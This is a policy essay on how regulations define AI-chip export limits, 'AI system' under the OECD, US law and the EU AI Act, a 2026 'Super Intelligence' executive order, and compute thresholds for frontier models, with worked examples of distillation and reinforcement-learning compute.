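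Even a simple numerical limit needs careful drafting. Exporters complained that there were several ways to calculate the 2022 score, and the Bureau had to redefine it in 2023. Chip factories have a harder time than exporters because they cannot easily calculate the score from the design files they receive. The Bureau gave them a cruder test, which requires them to investigate further if a product will have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

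Chipmakers can also comply by designing chips to fit the limit, and a well-chosen limit makes them give up a lot of performance to do so. Nvidia's A800 exchanged data at two-thirds of the A100's rate but calculated just as fast. Its H20 had about 85% less calculating speed than the H100, Nvidia's leading chip when the 2023 rule came out.

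## "AI system": from a list of techniques to the capacity to infer

Export officials can have a laboratory measure how fast a chip calculates, but lawmakers who want to regulate artificial intelligence have no comparable test, so they have to describe the software in words. They can name the techniques that make a program AI or describe what such a program does. Between 2019 and 2024, the OECD, the US Congress and the European Union produced five versions of the definition, largely by altering one another's wording.

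### Five versions

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that coordinates economic policy, adopted its definition of "AI system" in May 2019 (Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* give the text). Congress used almost the same wording in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which mainly organises federal research. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which forbids some uses of AI and sets conditions for others. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the EU based Article 3(1) of the final AI Act on the revision.

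| Text | Objectives | What the software does | How it must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | Makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | On a machine |
| US statute, 2020 | "human-defined" | The same | On a machine; a second sentence mentions automated analysis and "model inference" |
| Commission's draft, 2021 | "human-defined" | Generates outputs, now including "content" | With a technique listed in Annex I |
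| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | "infers" how to generate such outputs | On a machine |
| AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | The same | On a machine, with some autonomy |

The American definition was broad from the start, but this did little harm in a law about research programmes. The AI Act can lead to heavy fines, so European companies read the Commission's draft closely.

### Why the annex went

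Annex I of the draft listed three groups of techniques. The first was machine learning. The second was "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", such as expert systems, the programs the Commission had worried about in 1992. The third was statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of revising a probability as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods. The draft would have let the Commission amend the list without a new law, so that the definition could keep up with the technology.

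Critics objected that the last group covered much ordinary software. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line uses statistics, and a delivery company's route planner uses optimisation. A list can also be too narrow, because it leaves out new techniques until an official notices and adds them. New York City's hiring law, adopted the same year, also names techniques.

The national governments deleted the annex in their negotiating position of December 2022. They moved machine learning and the logic-based approaches into the definition and dropped statistics and optimisation. In June 2023 the European Parliament named no technique and followed the OECD's wording closely. The OECD was by then revising that wording, partly with the European law in mind, as Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported. The OECD adopted the new text on November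 8, 2023, and the EU's negotiators reached their deal a month later.

Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, explains that the techniques that allow a system to infer "include" machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Part of Annex I's list therefore survives as an explanation of the word "infers", but the Commission can no longer amend it.

### Objectives that nobody wrote down

The phrase "human-defined objectives" fits a program that plans delivery routes, because an engineer has told it to minimise distance. It fits a language model less well. Engineers define a training objective, initially to predict the next word in a huge body of text, but nobody writes down an aim such as "answer politely" or "agree with the user too readily". The model picks up such tendencies from its training data and from later feedback on its answers. A user's request is also a human-defined objective,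 but it explains only part of what the model does.

According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the 2023 revision aimed partly to clarify that objectives may be implicit and that inputs may come from machines as well as people. In its explanation, the OECD maintained that a system's objectives can always be traced back to the human who began its development, but added that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives and sometimes set objectives for other systems.

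An AI agent that divides a job among several other agents fits that description. Under the American statute, a company could argue that the other agents are not "artificial intelligence" because no human defined their objectives. The argument would probably fail, because the statute covers a system that "can" pursue human-defined objectives, and these agents could take instructions from a person. The statute also omits "content", so a chatbot that writes stories qualifies only if a court treats its text as a series of predictions. That reading is technically reasonable, but most people wouldn't describe a story that way.

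### Seven elements, one filter

The definition in Article 3(1) has applied since February 2, 2025. That month the European Commission approved the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which it formally adopted in July. The guidelines divide the definition into seven elements. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

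Most elements of the definition exclude almost nothing. An AI system must be "machine-based", which covers quantum computers and even biological systems that can compute. It must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system meets this condition if it produces an output that a person has not exactly specified, even if a person typed in all the data. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it may keep learning while in use, but the word "may" makes this element optional.

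The objectives can be explicit, such as a quantity that the program minimises, or implicit, so that an observer has to deduce them from the system's behaviour. The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The guidelines classify these by how much they leave for people to decide, so a recommendation that a company applies automatically becomes a decision. The outputs must also be able to "influence physical or virtual environments". A robot arm influences physical environments, and nearly any program that changes data influences virtual ones.

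The remaining element is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Commission calls this capacity indispensable. It also reads "infers how to" as referring mainly to the building phase, when developers use "AI techniques" to derive a model from data or from knowledge that experts have encoded. Although Article 3(1) describes a function, the Commission's reading makes the definition depend on technique again, because a company has to ask how developers built a product to find out whether it is an AI system.

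### What the guidelines leave out

Under recital 12, the definition should not cover "simpler traditional software systems", or systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". To put this into practice, the Commission described four kinds of excluded system.

The clearest exclusion is basic data processing, such as a database that finds last month's customers or a dashboard that charts sales without recommending anything. The guidelines also exclude simple predictors, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average. This exclusion covers every system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically uses machine learning. Taken literally, this would exclude a neural network that forecasts no better than an average.

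Systems that improve mathematical optimisation also fall outside the definition, including some that use machine learning to speed up weather simulations or allocate a satellite's bandwidth. The Commission concedes that these can infer but thinks they do not go beyond basic data processing. It suggests that use "in consolidated manner for many years" is one sign of this. This is a strange test for a law meant to last, because every successful technique will eventually have been in use for many years. Banks, for example, used neural networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s.

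The last exclusion is for "classical heuristics", meaning rules of thumb that find a good answer without learning from data. The Commission's example is a chess program that looks several moves ahead, assumes that each side will choose its best move, and scores the positions with a formula. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked in much this way, and the OECD uses it as an example of a system whose complex reasoning contributes to its intelligence. The OECD therefore treats as AI a kind of program that the Commission treats as ordinary software, although their definitions share nearly all their wording. The Commission's guidelines are also inconsistent on this point, since they list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI.

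### Four hard cases

Suppose a public authority uses a benefits calculator with rules such as "if weekly income is below €300, pay €80". Officials took the rules from the statute and programmers typed them in. Because people defined all the rules, the calculator is not an AI system. If the programmers instead put the same rules into a knowledge base, and a general-purpose program called an inference engine combined them to reach a result, the calculator would be an expert system. The guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although they also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without saying what distinguishes them. The second calculator is therefore probably an AI system, even though it pays every claimant the same amount as the first.

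The words "solely by natural persons" have also begun to age. In 2024 a drafter could assume that people wrote the rules in ordinary software, but AI models now write much of it. If a coding model chose some of the calculator's rules, natural persons did not define them alone, and an AI technique was used in the building phase. A court would probably hold that the coding model inferred and the calculator did not. Under the opposite reading, the definition would gradually cover most new software.

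Logistic regression is harder to classify. Lenders can use this statistical method to estimate the chance that an applicant will default. Suppose a formula fitted to past loans starts at −3 and adds 0.8 for each payment the applicant has missed. It converts a total of −3 into a 5% chance of default. Three missed payments raise the total to −0.6, which means a 35% chance. People chose the form of the equation, but the −3 and the 0.8 came from the data. This is learning from labelled examples, which the guidelines elsewhere treat as the standard case of machine learning. A neural network is built from many units that each do a similar sum.

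The guidelines nevertheless mention "linear or logistic regression methods" in their exclusion for optimisation. This may exclude only software that speeds up such calculations, or it may exclude the regression itself, as many readers have concluded. The difference matters because lenders have relied on logistic regression for decades, and credit scoring is one of the uses on which the Act imposes its heaviest duties.

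The definition excludes a standard spreadsheet that does not "incorporate AI enabled functionalities". As with Colorado's exclusion for spreadsheets, it is unclear how this applies to people who never use the built-in AI.

A language-model agent that books travel or edits files is easy to classify as an AI system because its developers used machine learning, it acts with little supervision, and its outputs change its environment. Deciding which legal duties apply to it is harder.

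| System | Commission's draft of 2021 | AI Act, as the guidelines read it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits calculator with typed-in rules | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| The same rules in an expert system | Covered | Probably covered |
| Credit score from logistic regression | Covered, as a statistical approach | Apparently not covered |
| Spreadsheet that averages a column | Arguably covered, as a statistical approach | Not covered, unless it has AI features |
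| Language-model agent | Covered | Covered |

### Broad definition, narrow duties

Defenders of so broad a definition usually argue that it decides very little alone. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, which regulates particular uses. It prohibits some, such as certain kinds of social scoring, treats others, such as hiring and credit, as "high-risk", and requires transparency for a few more. A spam filter is an AI system, but its maker can mostly ignore the Act. The law firm Linklaters, in Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On “AI systems”*, criticised the guidelines for leaving a large grey area but described the Act as "inch wide; mile deep". It thought that the technology in a regulated use would often clearly be AI, and that whether other technology counted as AI mattered little in practice.

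This design also lets lawmakers adjust the burden without reopening the definition, as they did in 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate regulation from the data protection package. The Parliament passed it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It postponed parts of the Act and took some products out of the high-risk rules if their failure would not endanger health or safety, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* reported. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives its publication date as July 24. The Omnibus apparently did not change the definition of "AI system". The definitions it added, according to the Council of the EU, are for small and medium-sized companies and the slightly larger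 "small mid-caps", which get lighter obligations.

Companies have complained that the definition still covers ordinary software. Even a firm with no high-risk product must check which of its programs are AI systems, and according to the guidelines no exhaustive list is possible. At least as first enacted, the Act also attached one duty to every AI system. From February 2025, companies had to ensure that staff who worked with such systems understood them well enough, which the European Commission calls "AI literacy". This may cost a small firm more than the guidelines' reassurance suggests, though the duty is light compared with the high-risk rules.

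The defence is weaker for software that is too simple to count. A high-risk duty applies only if the product is an AI system and someone uses it for a listed purpose, so a simple program can make a listed decision and escape the duty. Such programs can do great harm, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did from 2015 to 2019. It spread people's yearly income evenly across fortnights, wrongly concluded that many had received too much in benefits, and unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of them. The central calculation was an average, which the guidelines treat as a typical example of software that is not AI. Linklaters' point holds for most face recognition but not for benefits or credit, where old methods work well enough to be popular.

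The EU could have covered those uses whatever software they involved. California's privacy agency deleted its definition of artificial intelligence for roughly this reason, and Colorado's second law regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead. This approach seems better for decisions about individuals, because a claimant who is refused suffers the same loss whatever kind of program was used. It would not suit every part of the AI Act, because rules on deepfakes or on training large models concern dangers that a table of benefit rates doesn't present.

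Other laws may also borrow a definition that does little harm in its original law, as the American sentencing guidelines did with "computer". Legislatures now often draw on the OECD's wording, and Colorado's 2024 law copied it closely. A legislature that adopts the wording without the AI Act's short list of uses would regulate a very large share of modern software.

### A model without a purpose

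Sorting AI by use caused a different problem with general-purpose models. The Commission's draft imposed duties according to a system's "intended purpose", the use for which its provider intends it. A program sold to rank job applicants has a high-risk intended purpose, but a language model that can rank applicants, write poems and debug code has no specific one, so the draft gave its provider no duties. The duties would have fallen instead on a smaller company that built a hiring tool on the model, even though that company had not chosen the training data and might be unable to examine the model.

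National governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT made it obvious. Under a compromise text of November 2021, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the system under the Act. A year later the governments took nearly the opposite position, that general-purpose systems should carry some of the high-risk duties if customers might put them to high-risk uses. Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on such models, and the dispute nearly stopped the Act from passing. The December 2023 deal added a chapter on "general-purpose AI models".

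Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", however the provider sells it. It gives training on large amounts of data "using self-supervision at scale" only as an example. Self-supervision means learning by predicting missing parts of the data. The definition is therefore based on what a model can do, and a model needs no intended purpose to meet it. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

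The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system. A model is a component that becomes an AI system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The model's provider must document it, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data, though the rules are lighter for some open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, and the Act presumes that these duties apply above a threshold of training compute.

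Both layers apply to a travel-booking agent. The developer of the underlying model has the duties in the new chapter. The agent is an AI system with no high-risk purpose, so few duties apply to it unless an employer uses it to shortlist job applicants. That changes the agent's intended purpose, and the Act can then treat the employer as the provider of a high-risk system, with paperwork that a small firm may not expect.

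"Significant generality" and "competently" have no numerical thresholds, so their meaning can shift as people come to expect more of AI. Under the preamble's rough guide, a model with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. Models of that size already run on phones. Unless the Commission or a court raises the standard, this part of the definition will widen, as "high speed" did in the American definition of "computer", and cover models that nobody had in mind in 2023.

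### "Super Intelligence"

President Trump's Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026 changed the name of the technology, whereas in the earlier cases the legal text or the technology itself changed. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) quotes the order as telling agencies not to "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms.

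The executive order defines Super Intelligence as whatever the 2020 statute calls artificial intelligence. This includes spam filters, because they make predictions for a human-defined objective. AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, and federal law covers the same technologies as before unless Congress acts.

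The White House reasoned that today's leading systems far exceed what people imagined when they coined "artificial intelligence". That is true of those systems, but the order applies the new name, "super intelligence", to everything in the old definition, which has no test of capability. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. Inside the Suits calculated that the deadline was November 28.

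So far the new term has caused confusion more than any change in legal duties. Wiley warned that federal vocabulary could diverge from state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes. The day after the order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Giella found in December that some federal agencies were using both terms, sometimes on the same page. The State Department's page on its AI supply-chain initiative has "Super Intelligence" near the top and "AI" four times below. Representative Ted Lieu of California predicted that Congress would reserve the new term for language models near or at the level the term ordinarily implies.

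The statutory definition would matter a great deal if Congress did use the term. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, by which he plainly meant systems far beyond today's. A bill that banned "Super Intelligence" and took its definition from the executive order would also ban spam filters. To avoid that, its drafters would have to state how capable a system must be, which neither the 2020 statute nor Article 3(1) does.

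## "Frontier model" defined by training compute

Lawmakers who want to single out the most capable AI models have mostly relied on training compute rather than specifying how capable a model must be. Training compute is the total number of operations, chiefly additions and multiplications, that a developer's chips perform during training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The export limits on AI chips instead concern speed, measured in FLOP per second. Total compute also depends on running time, so a data centre that runs for a year can perform as many operations as one twelve times as fast that runs for a month.

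Developers book chips months in advance and know roughly how much compute a model will take before training starts, but nobody can test its abilities until it exists. A very large training run needs thousands of chips, which are hard to hide from the data centre's owner. Compute also predicted ability fairly well for years. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that language models' errors in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as model size, training data and compute grew.

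### Six operations per parameter

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter: one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Total training compute is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

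where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large "dense" language models, in which every parameter helps to process every token.

Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the American one of 10^26.

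A developer can also calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, so 20,000 of them running at half that speed would finish training the same model in about 42 days.

The Commission accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 operations but uses 1.04 × 10^25 is within that margin and over the threshold, although the Commission expects companies with estimates below the threshold to keep monitoring their totals. Every operation counts equally, regardless of the numbers' bit length, unlike in the 2006 American formula for exported computers.

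### The American threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government. The order defined these models mainly by what they could do, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to do such things. In annotations that the think tank CNAS (2023) published a few days later, Paul Scharre explained that the order included these models because a few hundred dollars of extra training can often remove a model's refusals.

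A definition like that is hard to apply before a model exists, so the order relied on numerical thresholds until the Commerce Department set technical conditions. Developers had to report a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could reach 10^20 operations a second, which is fast enough to perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

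President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025), but state legislators kept its computing threshold. California enacted Senate Bill 53 that September. The bill, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model whose developer used more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations" to train it. A foundation model has broad training data, a general purpose and many possible uses. A statement quoted in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill tied the threshold to companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, sponsors narrowed the bill to address opposition, partly by excluding foundation models below the threshold.

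New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute also cost more than $100 million. It separately covered models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained using the larger model. An amendment of March 27, 2026 removed both the cost test and the distillation rule, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now matches California's almost word for word and takes effect on January 1, 2027. In both states, the heaviest duties fall only on developers with large revenues.

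The $100 million test would have aged as chips became cheaper to rent. At half its peak speed, an H100 needs about 56 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour, the run costs $112 million. At $1.50 it costs $84 million, and the same model would no longer meet the definition. That would have kept the law focused on big spenders, but a lower training cost doesn't make a model safer.

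### The European presumption

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, but crossing it only creates a presumption. Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with a cumulative total of more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which may be well before training ends.

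The developer can try to rebut the presumption. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the European Commission does not treat this as a fixed level. A developer could therefore present test results showing that its model, though over the threshold, is far less capable than the leading ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards do not justify an exemption, because the Commission regards them as part of managing the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

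The 2025 guidelines also set a compute threshold for the wider category of "general-purpose AI model", which the Act defines without one. Under the Commission's rough criterion, a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate text or speech, or images or video from text. Slaughter and May, a law firm, reported that the consultation draft had set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of the small models it had used as examples, which academics and non-profit groups had trained for research, were unrepresentative.

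The new threshold of 10^23 operations is supposed to correspond to a model with about a billion parameters, the rough guide in the Act's preamble, but the correspondence is loose. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train, while one with 3.8 billion took only 7.5 × 10^22, because the smaller model was trained on eleven times as many tokens. The larger model would therefore qualify only by parameters and the smaller one only by compute. The compute threshold is also not conclusive. Software that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if training it took 10^24 operations, and a model below 10^23 is general-purpose if it competently handles a wide range of tasks.

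### What goes into the total

The texts all count pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge quantities of text, but they differ on much of what else counts.

| Compute spent on | EU AI Act, as the guidelines read it | California, and New York as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
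| Generating private training data with another model | Counts, including data the developer discards | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training helper models, such as one that scores answers | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and safety tests | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Running the finished model for customers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

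The Commission's rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, with exceptions such as research that only teaches the researchers something. The American statutes list the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". If a developer uses 2 × 10^25 operations to generate training data before the original run begins, a California lawyer could reasonably argue that those operations count or that they don't.

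The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the change uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is instead a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company could therefore acquire legal duties only because the original developer kept its figures secret. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach either threshold.

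California defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 test. On the most natural reading, this excludes a company that downloads a frontier model and adds a little training, because the company did not use that much compute itself. Neither rule would cover the modification that worried Scharre. A few hundred dollars buys roughly 10^20 operations, which may be enough to remove a frontier model's refusals but is a tiny share of the model's total training compute.

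### More models above the threshold

Training compute is outgrowing fixed thresholds, much as computer speeds outgrew the old MTOPS limits. The compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold over 13 years, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that pace, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute crosses any threshold about 20 months after the leader.

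The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. By June 2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 such models. It put xAI's Grok 3, released that February, among the first above 10^26. These are outside estimates, since most leading developers no longer publish the figure. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. A relative test, limited to models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, covered a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year.

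*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a threshold of 10^26 operations puts little burden on industry because only a few companies can train at that scale, and only once or twice a year. The argument depends on raising the threshold over time. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, but California and New York would need their legislatures to act.

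### More ability below the threshold

Unlike MTOPS, training compute also becomes a less accurate measure over time, because better model designs, data and training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The uncertainty was wide, with plausible halving times between 5 and 14 months.

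If training a model with a given ability takes just over 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls threefold a year, it will take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. California's definition would stop covering new models with that ability almost at once, and the EU's presumption would stop applying during the third year. If the requirement halved every 14 months instead, the two-year figure would be 3 × 10^25. If it halved every five months, the figure would be 3.6 × 10^24, already below the European threshold. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, and the rate may have changed since.

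The threshold therefore covers more and more models that are unremarkable for their time, while newer models below it have abilities that were once remarkable. Raising it would exclude more of the unremarkable models, but it would also leave more models with those abilities uncovered.

How much the second problem matters depends on the law's purpose. A law meant to monitor the newest and least understood models should stop covering an ability once it becomes common. But some abilities remain dangerous after they become common. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Such help is no safer three years after the first model could provide it, and it may be more dangerous because more people can train or obtain such a model. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind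 the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### Teachers and students

Distillation is a faster way to build a capable model that stays under the threshold. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, has it write answers, explanations or worked solutions, and trains a smaller "student" model on them. The student learns from cleaner material than ordinary web text and can gain much of the teacher's ability with far less compute.

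Suppose a dense teacher model has a trillion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of training data. Running a model uses about two operations per parameter per token, so this step takes 2 × 10^24. A student model with 70 billion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, which takes 6.3 × 10^24. Under the EU guidelines, the developer adds the last two figures but not the teacher's training compute, so the student's total is 8.3 × 10^24, below the threshold.

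In *s1*, a paper from early 2025, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues further trained an openly available model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or very roughly 10^19 operations, about a millionth of the EU threshold. On competition mathematics, the resulting model beat o1-preview, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, by up to 27%. This is limited evidence, because the original model had already learned a great deal of mathematics and a mathematics contest is a narrow test. But it shows that the last step of training, which uses the least compute, can add an ability while barely increasing the total.

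New York addressed this problem before the 2026 amendment. An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate defined "knowledge distillation" as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model, however much compute its training took. The rule targeted the right models, but a compute threshold isn't enough to apply it, because someone has to compare the two models' capabilities. It might also have covered a smaller model whose developer never dealt with the larger model's developer and collected the larger model's answers through an ordinary account.

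The Commission's choice to leave out the teacher's compute has the opposite weakness. A capable student model gets the same treatment as a small one that sorts e-mail on a phone, unless the Commission notices the capable model and designates it. The choice is understandable, because if every student inherited its teacher's compute, the e-mail sorter could count as a systemic risk.

### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

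In 2023 nearly all of a leading model's compute went into pre-training. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and the training software reinforces the attempts that succeed. They also let finished models work longer on each question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls pre-training compute a good example of how a proxy can go wrong, because both these uses have grown in relative importance.

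The current texts deal with reinforcement learning reasonably well, whereas a definition that named only "pre-training" would probably have been obsolete within two years. If a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model is a frontier model in California. Cooley warned that later training can push a model across the threshold when the original run did not. Under the EU guidelines, a developer's further training of its own model always counts toward that model's total, even after release.

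Compute spent while a model runs is harder for a training-compute threshold to capture. A user can have a model reason for longer, write a hundred answers and keep the best, or run a team of copies on one job, and none of this changes the training compute. In the *s1* experiment, making the model keep reasoning raised its score on one contest from 50% to 57%. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches any duty to such use. Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, it also lists ways a developer could reach frontier abilities while staying below a threshold, such as spending unusually large amounts of compute on running the model, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or enlarging a model that someone has already trained.

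Adding the compute of everyday use to the total would be a poor fix, because the threshold would then select the most popular model, which may not be the most capable. If customers gave the 400-billion-parameter model a million jobs a day, each of 10 million tokens, running it for five days would take more operations than training it did.

The table applies the rules to these invented models. "Yes" in the European column means that the presumption applies.

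| Model | Compute that counts | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| The same model after its developer adds 7 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | 1.06 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| The trillion-parameter teacher | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Its 70-billion-parameter student | 8.3 × 10^24 in the EU | No, unless the Commission designates it | No |
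| The same student, spending 100 times as much compute on each answer | Unchanged | No, unless the Commission designates it | No |

### Who checks the figure

A laboratory can't measure training compute from the finished model, so a regulator needs another way to check the figure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group prepared for the governor, counts it as a strength of the measure that data centre operators may be able to verify a developer's figure. No government has yet set up a system for this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the regimes it examined rely on what developers report and have no independent way to detect an undisclosed run or an incomplete total.

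Large training runs may also become easier to hide. Developers have usually trained a model in one place because the chips must constantly exchange results. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that distributed training, which spreads the work over many small clusters, could let someone train a dangerous model without any single cluster attracting attention. A government could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, limiting the memory of unmonitored ones or asking Internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. All three are more intrusive than watching a few giant data centres, and a competent adversary might evade detection by Internet providers.

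### A filter with a second stage

The best-known early critique of compute thresholds is Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, that smaller models were already outperforming larger ones, and that governments were overestimating their ability to predict what a given amount of compute would produce. Hooker thought a fixed threshold was likely to fail and that any threshold should at least be updated as the field changed. The growth of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning has since confirmed much of this argument.

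Later critics raised further objections that more accurate counting of compute would not resolve. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that models for different kinds of data need very different amounts of compute. The 2023 order had partly recognised this by setting a lower threshold for biology. The report adds that compute is no indication of how widely people will use a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that thresholds set developers' duties as models become more capable but do little to determine who may obtain those capabilities.

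Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms and make only modest claims for the thresholds. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one currently available. The California report concludes that thresholds, if governments use them at all, may work best as a cheap first filter for developers that deserve closer attention, and *Beyond Training* likewise keeps them as a pre-screen. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes letting governments halt dangerous training, argues more strongly for compute limits. It argues that tests of dangerous abilities can miss unforeseen failures and come too late to prevent the training, whereas a compute limit applies before either problem arises.

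This defence is fairly convincing for a filter that has a second stage. A false alarm then means only some paperwork for the developer, and officials have another way to reach a model that the filter misses. The EU has both safeguards, at least on paper, because a developer can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate a smaller model. California and New York have neither, so whether a model counts as a frontier model depends on whether its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, however mediocre or dangerous it is. This matters less in the states than it would in the EU, since their laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Wrongly including a model therefore burdens its developer little, but a dangerous model below the threshold is exempt from even these modest duties.

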